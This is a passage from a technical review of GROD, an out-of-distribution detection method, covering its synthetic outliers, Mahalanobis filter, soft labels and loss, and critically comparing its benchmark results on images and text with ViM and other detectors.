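The push is a fixed distance, so its effect depends on the scale of the features. The 2024 settings use $a = 0.001$ when both PCA and LDA are available and $a = 0.1$ when only PCA is. A standard vision transformer's features have 768 dimensions, so a feature that differs from the mean by about 1 in each dimension is about 28 from the mean. A push of 0.1 increases this distance by about 0.4%, and a push of 0.001 by less than 0.004%. At this scale, the outlier is almost identical to an ID feature before GROD adds the Gaussian noise.

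The extremes of a batch are also less extreme than those of the full training set. If 64 features are random draws from a continuous distribution, on average 1 in 65 ID inputs (1.5%) lies beyond the largest of them in a given direction, and another 1.5% lies beyond the smallest. For a class with six examples in the batch, the share is one in seven (14%) on each side. Many of the outliers GROD generates with LDA could therefore lie well inside the region the class occupies.

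GROD's outliers start much closer to ordinary ID features than VOS's do, so GROD relies more on its filter and soft labels to avoid training the network to reject ID inputs.

### The filter and the soft labels

The filter compares an outlier's Mahalanobis distance from the centre with the average distance of the ID features. Suppose the ID features form a two-dimensional Gaussian cluster around (0, 0), with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Their average Mahalanobis distance is 1.25. The filter would discard a synthetic outlier at (3.3, 0), which has a distance of 1.1. It would keep one at (0, 0.9), which has a distance of 1.8, even though that outlier is closer to the centre in ordinary distance.

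The filter is harder to apply in a real network. The 2024 version estimates the covariance matrix from the current batch, but a batch of 64 features varies in at most 63 directions, and the feature space has 768 dimensions. The matrix therefore has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. The pseudo-inverse, a common substitute, usually gives all 64 features the same distance from their mean. Every feature pushed outward would then be slightly farther from the mean than average, so the filter would remove few outliers unless it required a margin. Estimating the covariance matrix from many batches would avoid this problem.

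An outlier that passes the filter gets a soft label based on its Mahalanobis distances. For example, with two known classes, an outlier near class 1 might get the label (0.3, 0, 0.7) instead of the hard label (0, 0, 1), where the last number is for the outlier class.

Soft labels matter most when an outlier almost coincides with an ID feature. Suppose the network trains equally often on an ID feature with the label (1, 0, 0) and on an outlier at nearly the same position. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average of the two targets. With the hard label, this average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), so class 1 and the outlier class tie. With the soft label, it is (0.65, 0, 0.35), so the network assigns the ID feature to class 1.

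There is no standard way to measure the quality of synthetic outliers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they judge theirs mainly by detection results and feature plots, and that they have not compared outlier quality numerically with other methods.

### What the loss penalises

GROD trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = (1-\gamma)L_1 + \gamma L_2$$

$L_1$ is the ordinary cross-entropy over all $K+1$ outputs. $L_2$ first adds together the probabilities of the known classes, then computes the cross-entropy for the choice between "known" and "outlier":

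$$L_1 = -\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} y_k \log p_k, \qquad L_2 = -\,y_{\text{known}}\log p_{\text{known}} - y_{K+1}\log p_{K+1}$$

Here $y$ is the target, $p$ is the network's output, and "known" stands for the sum over the first $K$ classes.

Suppose the network outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where the last number is the probability of the outlier class. If the input is an outlier with a hard label, both losses are $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$. If the input is ID and belongs to class 1, $L_1$ is $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$. $L_2$ is only $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$, because it ignores the 0.3 that the network assigned to the wrong known class. The table shows the total loss for three values of $\gamma$:

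| Target | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID input of class 1: (1, 0, 0) | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.470 | 0.308 | 0.146 |
| Outlier, hard label: (0, 0, 1) | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Outlier, soft label: (0.3, 0, 0.7) | 1.765 | 1.643 | 1.753 | 1.704 | 1.656 |

Raising $\gamma$ lowers the loss for the ID input but leaves the loss for the hard-labelled outlier unchanged. The reason is that $L_1$ already contains all of $L_2$. Splitting the ordinary cross-entropy into two parts gives

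$$L = L_2 + (1-\gamma)\Big[-\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \frac{p_k}{p_{\text{known}}}\Big]$$

The expression in brackets measures confusion among the known classes, and $\gamma$ only reduces the weight of this expression. The choice between "known" and "outlier" always has a weight of 1.

Once some training examples have the outlier label, ordinary cross-entropy penalises the network for accepting them as heavily as $L_2$ does, although Zhou and colleagues present $L_2$ as a penalty that cross-entropy lacks. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the outlier logit is $p_{K+1} - y_{K+1}$ for every value of $\gamma$, so training pushes that logit equally hard with or without $L_2$. In the example, the derivative is 0.1 for the ID input and −0.9 for the hard-labelled outlier.

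$\gamma$ can still affect training by changing the relative importance of the two tasks. The loss for the hard-labelled outlier is 4.5 times the loss for the ID input at $\gamma = 0$ and 16 times at $\gamma = 0.9$. GROD trains with AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels the overall size of the gradients, so their relative sizes matter more. A high $\gamma$ therefore shifts training towards separating ID inputs from outliers and away from telling the known classes apart.

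With soft labels, the loss for an outlier also depends on $\gamma$. The target (0.3, 0, 0.7) specifies how likely the input is to be an outlier and which known class it resembles. Raising $\gamma$ gives the resemblance less weight, which lowers the loss from 1.765 towards 1.643, but it still adds no outlier penalty. The soft label itself weakens the training signal that raises the outlier logit. The derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is now −0.6 instead of −0.9, and it reaches zero once the outlier class has a probability of 0.7.

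The 2024 version sets $\gamma$ to 0.1 in its main experiments. This lowers the loss for the example's ID input by only 8%, from 0.511 to 0.470. GROD's training is therefore close to ordinary cross-entropy on ID data and synthetic outliers, and most of any gain from training probably comes from the outliers.

### Zero, one and three clusters of outliers

Zhou and colleagues experimented with zero, one or three clusters of synthetic outliers in the plane, and set the weight $\gamma$ of the second loss to 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

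Without synthetic outliers, $L_2$ had little error to reduce, and the networks tended to accept every test point. For example, if a network gives an ID input an outlier probability of 0.0001, $L_2$ is also about 0.0001. Its gradient is tiny, and a training step along it lowers the outlier logit even further.

A higher $\gamma$ made the networks somewhat more likely to recognise outliers, but not reliably. The improvement must be indirect, since $\gamma$ doesn't change the formula for the push on the outlier logit. Weaker pressure to separate the known classes may leave the outlier class with a less extreme logit. At $\gamma = 1$, nothing in the loss distinguishes the two known classes, and accuracy on them fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

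A single cluster of synthetic outliers improved detection markedly, but some networks still classified the known classes correctly without learning to recognise the outliers. Choosing $\gamma$ still meant trading off classification against outlier detection.

With three clusters around the ID data, the networks consistently did well at both tasks, and $\gamma$ mattered much less. This fits the algebra, because $L_1$ alone trains the outlier class when there are suitable examples. Zhou and colleagues still kept $L_2$ in GROD because they expected that, in a high-dimensional feature space, the boundary of the ID data would be much harder to cover with outliers.

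The toy results support training on varied outliers, but they are weaker evidence for GROD's way of choosing them. In two dimensions, three clusters can cover most of the directions an outlier might come from, but in 768 dimensions, the extremes along a few directions leave most of the space around the data empty, and real outliers may lie there.

The toy outliers also had the advantage of passing through the whole transformer as input points, so training could bend the boundary around the known classes. GROD inserts its synthetic outliers just before the final layer. If that layer is linear, the outlier class has a convex region, so the layer can't reject outliers on both sides of a known class without rejecting the class itself. The VOS variant with an outlier class has the same limit. Fine-tuning can rearrange the ID features to reduce this conflict, and soft labels make the outlier targets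 less strict, but neither removes the limit on the final layer.

### Scoring with a modified ViM

The final detection score does not rely on the outlier class alone. GROD adjusts the network's logits for use with ViM, which expects one logit for each known class, then gives ViM the adjusted logits and the features. The score is the softmax probability of ViM's extra logit $f_{\text{extra}}$, which grows with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features:

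$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{f_{\text{extra}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k} + e^{f_{\text{extra}}}}$$

Suppose the logits for two known classes are 6 and 0, so the classifier is very confident in the first. If the extra logit is 2, the ViM score is 1.8% and the input looks like ID data. If the part of the feature vector outside the main directions is three times as long, the extra logit is 6 and the score rises to 50%. ViM can therefore flag an input that the final layer classifies confidently, including one that lies outside the convex region of the outlier class.

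GROD's results combine the effects of its training and its post-processor, ViM, which also works on networks trained without outliers. A gain over the softmax baseline could therefore come partly or entirely from ViM. The fairest baseline is ViM on the same transformer after ordinary fine-tuning.

In the 2024 procedure, GROD keeps the trained network with the highest validation accuracy on the known classes. This avoids using real outliers for tuning, but the choice doesn't take detection performance into account, so the network may not be the best detector.

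### From the workshop to the 2026 paper

The workshop version by Zhou and Wang already combined synthetic outliers, an outlier penalty and PAC theory. The preprint was still titled *GROD* in October 2024. The 2026 paper's title refers to the learning theory instead, and its abstract now describes the synthetic outliers as "soft".

That word reflects a change in the algorithm. The 2024 version defines the loss with one-hot labels, which assign each input entirely to one class. The revised version can split a label among classes and uses Mahalanobis distance to set the shares. The formula for the loss stayed the same, but $\gamma$ now also affects how much the network learns about which known class an outlier resembles.

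The 2024 algorithm also lists $a$ as a parameter that the network learns during training. This could work against placing outliers near the boundary. Outliers further from the ID data are easier to recognise, so adjusting $a$ only to reduce the loss may push them further out. A fixed value avoids this problem but has to suit the scale of each network's features.

The 2024 experiments used a vision transformer for images and BERT for text. Later versions added two models that generate text, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For images, the final version starts from DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels.

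## What GROD achieved on images and text

Zhou and colleagues tested GROD on three image tasks and two text tasks. For images, they fine-tuned a DINO vision transformer (ViT-B/16) for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200. For text, they fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiments compared GROD with five post-processors (the softmax baseline, ODIN, ViM, GEN and ASH) and three training methods (G-ODIN, NPOS and CIDER) on the same pretrained networks. GEN scores how concentrated the class probabilities are, ASH removes the smaller feature values before computing a score, and G-ODIN is a trainable version of ODIN.

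None of these methods trains on real outliers, so Zhou and colleagues consider it unfair to compare them with outlier exposure, which does. An earlier preprint included such a comparison, with three outlier sets for CIFAR-100. GROD averaged 22.3% FPR95, compared with 45.8% for standard outlier exposure and 24.5% for POEM, which selects the most informative real outliers. On Tiny ImageNet, standard outlier exposure was slightly better than GROD (22.0% against 24.0%).

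The tests used OpenOOD, so GROD's FPR95 presumably treats outliers as the positive class.

### Average results on images

ViM had the lowest average FPR95 among the competing methods on all three image tasks:

| ID data | Outlier sets | ViM | GROD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 5.41% | 3.01% | 2.40 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 24.28% | 18.85% | 5.43 points |
| ImageNet-200 | 5 | 33.05% | 30.90% | 2.15 points |

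Results on individual outlier sets varied far more than these averages. For CIFAR-10, GROD's FPR95 was 14.46% with CIFAR-100 as outliers and averaged 0.7% on the other five sets. For ImageNet-200, it was 65.82% on SSB-hard, the set of near outliers from ImageNet-21K, and averaged 22.2% on the other four. To catch 95% of outliers like those in SSB-hard, a user would have to reject about two thirds of the familiar images.

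GROD had the lowest FPR95, counting ties, on nine of the 17 test sets. The AUPR results for CIFAR-100 show a similar pattern. The table gives GROD's result and the best result from any other method:

| Outliers | AUPR-In, GROD | AUPR-In, best other | AUPR-Out, GROD | AUPR-Out, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 87.1% (NPOS) | 86.2% | 85.9% (NPOS) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.2% | 98.1% (GEN) | 98.2% | 96.3% (GEN) |
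| Handwritten digits | 68.3% | 62.7% (NPOS) | 96.0% | 96.7% (ViM) |
| House numbers | 95.0% | 96.8% (CIDER) | 98.6% | 99.5% (CIDER) |
| Textures | 99.8% | 100.0% (ViM) | 100.0% | 99.7% (GEN) |
| Scenes | 92.7% | 99.5% (ViM) | 99.9% | 99.7% (ASH) |
| Average | 89.3% | 88.0% (ViM) | 96.5% | 95.4% (GEN) |

GROD has the best average AUPR-In and AUPR-Out across the six sets, though it leads on only two of them by AUPR-In and four by AUPR-Out. It rarely does badly compared with the other methods, each of which does poorly on at least one set. This consistency is useful when a user can't predict which outliers will arrive.

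Some of the competing methods performed poorly. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, ODIN had an AUPR-In of 43.7% and an AUPR-Out of 45.8%. Random scores give values that add up to about 100% whatever the mix of inputs, so ODIN did worse than guessing. In the earlier preprint, both of ODIN's values on this pair of datasets were above 90%. The comparison with ViM is therefore more informative than the number of methods GROD outperformed.

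### How much the training contributes

GROD's error rates are low partly because its network was already good. Regmi trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, from scratch on the CIFAR datasets and measured the softmax baseline. Combining those results with the ones from Zhou and colleagues gives a rough breakdown of average FPR95:

| Network and method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
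| ResNet-18 from scratch, softmax baseline | 29.9% | 57.5% |
| Pretrained DINO, softmax baseline | 11.0% | 38.2% |
| Pretrained DINO, ViM | 5.4% | 24.3% |
| Pretrained DINO, GROD | 3.0% | 18.9% |

The pretrained transformer contributes the most, about 19 points on each dataset. Its true contribution may be larger, because Regmi's outlier sets for CIFAR contained only far outliers, while those of Zhou and colleagues also included near ones. ViM contributes a further 6 and 14 points.

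GROD also uses ViM for scoring, so only the last step of the improvement can be credited to its synthetic outliers, its loss and its adjustment of the logits. That step is 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, or 9% of the total improvement, and 5.4 points on CIFAR-100, or 14%.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also shows how much the network matters. It tested several combined detectors with ResNet-18 on OpenOOD, and the best average AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 82.8%. GROD reached 93.8% with its pretrained transformer. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that ResNet-18 is OpenOOD's usual network for CIFAR and ImageNet-200. Most published results on these tasks therefore can't be compared directly with GROD's.

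The statement that GROD used no real outliers also needs qualifying, because DINO was pretrained on ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet consists of smaller versions of ImageNet photographs, so DINO had probably already trained, without labels, on some of the images used as outliers. This overlap can't easily explain GROD's lead over ViM, since both used the same pretrained network.

GROD's lead is also less certain with other networks. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the image tests with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, NPOS had a lower average FPR95 than GROD on CIFAR-100.

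### The 0.12% result

The workshop paper, *GROD*, reported a much larger improvement on CIFAR-10, from 21.97% for the softmax baseline to 0.12%, averaged over three outlier sets. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, one of the hardest standard tests for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the FPR95 was 0.16% in the earlier preprint and 14.46% in the 2026 paper.

On the same pair of datasets, GROD's AUPR-In fell from 99.97% in the earlier preprint to 97.2% in the 2026 paper, while ViM's only went from 95.6% to 95.1%, so a change in the test's difficulty doesn't seem to explain the drop. The algorithm and network details changed between versions, so the cause is unclear. The 2026 figures are the ones to use, and they are much closer to other detectors' results on this pair.

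### Film reviews and assistant requests

The text tasks used Yelp reviews as outliers for the film-review classifiers and requests with unknown intents as outliers for CLINC150. The table gives FPR95. For some baselines on GPT-2 and Llama, Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of obtaining the logits, and the table uses the better one.

| Task and model | Softmax | ViM | Best baseline | GROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
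| Film reviews, BERT | 57.7% | 64.0% | 57.6% (GEN) | 13.0% |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 100.0% | 84.8% | 57.8% (GEN) | 75.1% |
| Film reviews, Llama | 96.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% (ASH) | 83.3% |
| CLINC150, BERT | 37.1% | 29.3% | 29.3% (ViM) | 18.3% |
| CLINC150, GPT-2 | 41.8% | 27.5% | 27.5% (ViM) | 22.9% |
| CLINC150, Llama | 27.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% (ViM) | 21.6% |

The CLINC150 results are the most convincing evidence for GROD. It had the lowest FPR95 with all three models, 3.6 to 11 points below ViM's. Classification accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama, though, GROD's AUROC of 93.64% was just below ASH's 93.69%, and two baselines, GEN and ASH, had a higher AUPR-Out.

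The comparison leaves out the plain Mahalanobis score, which would have been a natural baseline. Podolskiy and colleagues had used it with RoBERTa to reach an FPR95 of about 7% on CLINC150 with all 150 intents. That result is not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues used a ten-class version of the dataset.

GROD's largest gain by far was with BERT on film reviews, where its AUROC was 96.6%, compared with 78.1% for the next best method. ViM alone did worse than the softmax baseline, so the improvement must come from the training. However, the model of wording that Arora and colleagues tested in 2021 had reached 98.7% on the same two kinds of review.

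GROD did not show the same gain with the other two models. With GPT-2, its FPR95 was 17 points higher than GEN's. That GEN result used a classifier without the added summary token that feature-based methods such as ViM need. With the token, GEN's FPR95 was 76.9%, slightly worse than GROD's.

The softmax figure of 100% for GPT-2 is odd, because with only two classes GEN and the softmax baseline should rank every input in the same order. GEN adds up $p_k^\gamma(1-p_k)^\gamma$ over the classes, which for two classes equals $2[p(1-p)]^\gamma$ and depends only on the larger probability $p$. The two methods give almost identical results with BERT and Llama. Rounding is a likely explanation for GPT-2. If the larger probability is so close to 1 that it is rounded to exactly 1, many reviews get the same softmax score, while GEN can still separate them by the tiny probability of the other class. In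 that case, a softmax baseline computed with more precision would probably have outperformed GROD here too.

The Llama result on film reviews is a poor test of any detector because the classifiers were only 54% to 76% accurate on a two-class task, where guessing gives about 50% and BERT exceeded 90%. An 8-billion-parameter model can do much better, so the fine-tuning had probably failed. This also weakens the earlier explanation for Llama's poor softmax scores, that a sentiment classifier does not need to preserve the difference between films and restaurants. GROD's false-positive rate of 83.3% is somewhat better than the 95% that random scores would give, but too high to be useful.

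### "Consistently" state of the art?

According to the conference paper's abstract, GROD "consistently achieves state-of-the-art (SOTA) performance across various data formats". The FPR95 results support this if it means the best average among the methods tested on the main image network. It is too strong as a general statement, given the GPT-2 and ResNet-50 exceptions and the eight image test sets on which another method had a lower FPR95.

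At least one of the averages also contains an error. For GEN on NINCO, with ImageNet-200 as ID data, the paper lists an AUROC of 42.59%, which is the same number as GEN's FPR95 on that set. Both values can't be right. At a false-positive rate of 42.59% the detector already recovers 95% of the positive class, and it recovers at least as much at every higher rate, so

$$\text{AUROC} \ge 0.95 \times (1 - 0.4259) = 54.5\%$$

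If GEN's true AUROC on NINCO were 85%, for example, its average over the five outlier sets would rise by 8.5 points. Its average AUROC on ImageNet-200 therefore can't be used to rank it against GROD. ASH's AUPR-Out results on the same task also repeat three of its AUPR-In values. Neither error affects the FPR95 comparison between GROD and ViM.

GROD's best-supported gains are its modest reductions in average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the DINO transformer, and its reductions on CLINC150 with three language models. The two-point gain on ImageNet-200 is less certain because it is small compared with the differences between outlier sets. The large gain with BERT on film reviews may be real, but it needs repeating with other models that have learned the task properly. All of these results come from GROD's developers, and no independent test seems to have appeared by December 2026.

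Besides the loose error bound and the lack of a direct measure of outlier quality, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to check by experiment, because training can miss the best available solution. In the earlier preprint, they also say that GROD is less effective at making outliers between classes when it can rarely use LDA, as with ImageNet-200. They did not test outlier exposure on text because they knew of no suitable collection of outlier texts.

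### Stronger results on the same benchmarks

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) appears to have that year's best result for CIFAR-100 on OpenOOD's six outlier sets. Its method extends an existing detection score with information about the path an image's representation takes through the network. With DINOv2 and a version of the Mahalanobis score, it had an average AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 8.3%, compared with 93.8% and 18.9% for GROD.

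DINOv2 had much more pretraining data than GROD's network, but this explains only part of the difference, because the same score on DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 25.5% without the path information. Two other transformers, BEiT-L and a large CLIP model, also reached an FPR95 below 10% when the method added path information to another Mahalanobis score. A good detection score on a strong pretrained network can therefore do better than GROD did, apparently without synthetic outliers.

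Methods based on CLIP do better than GROD on far outliers but worse on some near ones. *TINS* (2026) learns negative labels at test time to represent likely outliers. For CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 2.9% on far outliers and 33.4% on near outliers, compared with 14.6% and 27.3% for GROD. Averaged over all six sets, the FPR95 for TINS was about 13.1%, below GROD's 18.9%.

For CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as outliers, GROD's FPR95 of 14.46% is well below the 30.8% of *TINS* and the 37.3% of *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), another CLIP method. GROD may have an advantage because its network trains on the CIFAR images, whereas these methods match images to text. The papers may also use different conventions for FPR95, so small differences between them mean little.

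With the datasets reversed, so that CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers, GROD's AUROC was 84.9%, close to the 84.2% achieved by the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*. Fort and colleagues had exceeded 96% on this test in 2021. Their network used labels and a larger pretraining set, but their version pretrained without labels also did better than GROD.

Fewer recent results can be compared with GROD's on ImageNet-200, because recent work mostly tests smaller networks on it or uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With all 1,000 classes as ID data, *TINS* had an FPR95 of 61.7% on SSB-hard, not far from GROD's 65.8% with 200 classes. The two tasks differ, but neither method comes close to detecting these near outliers reliably.
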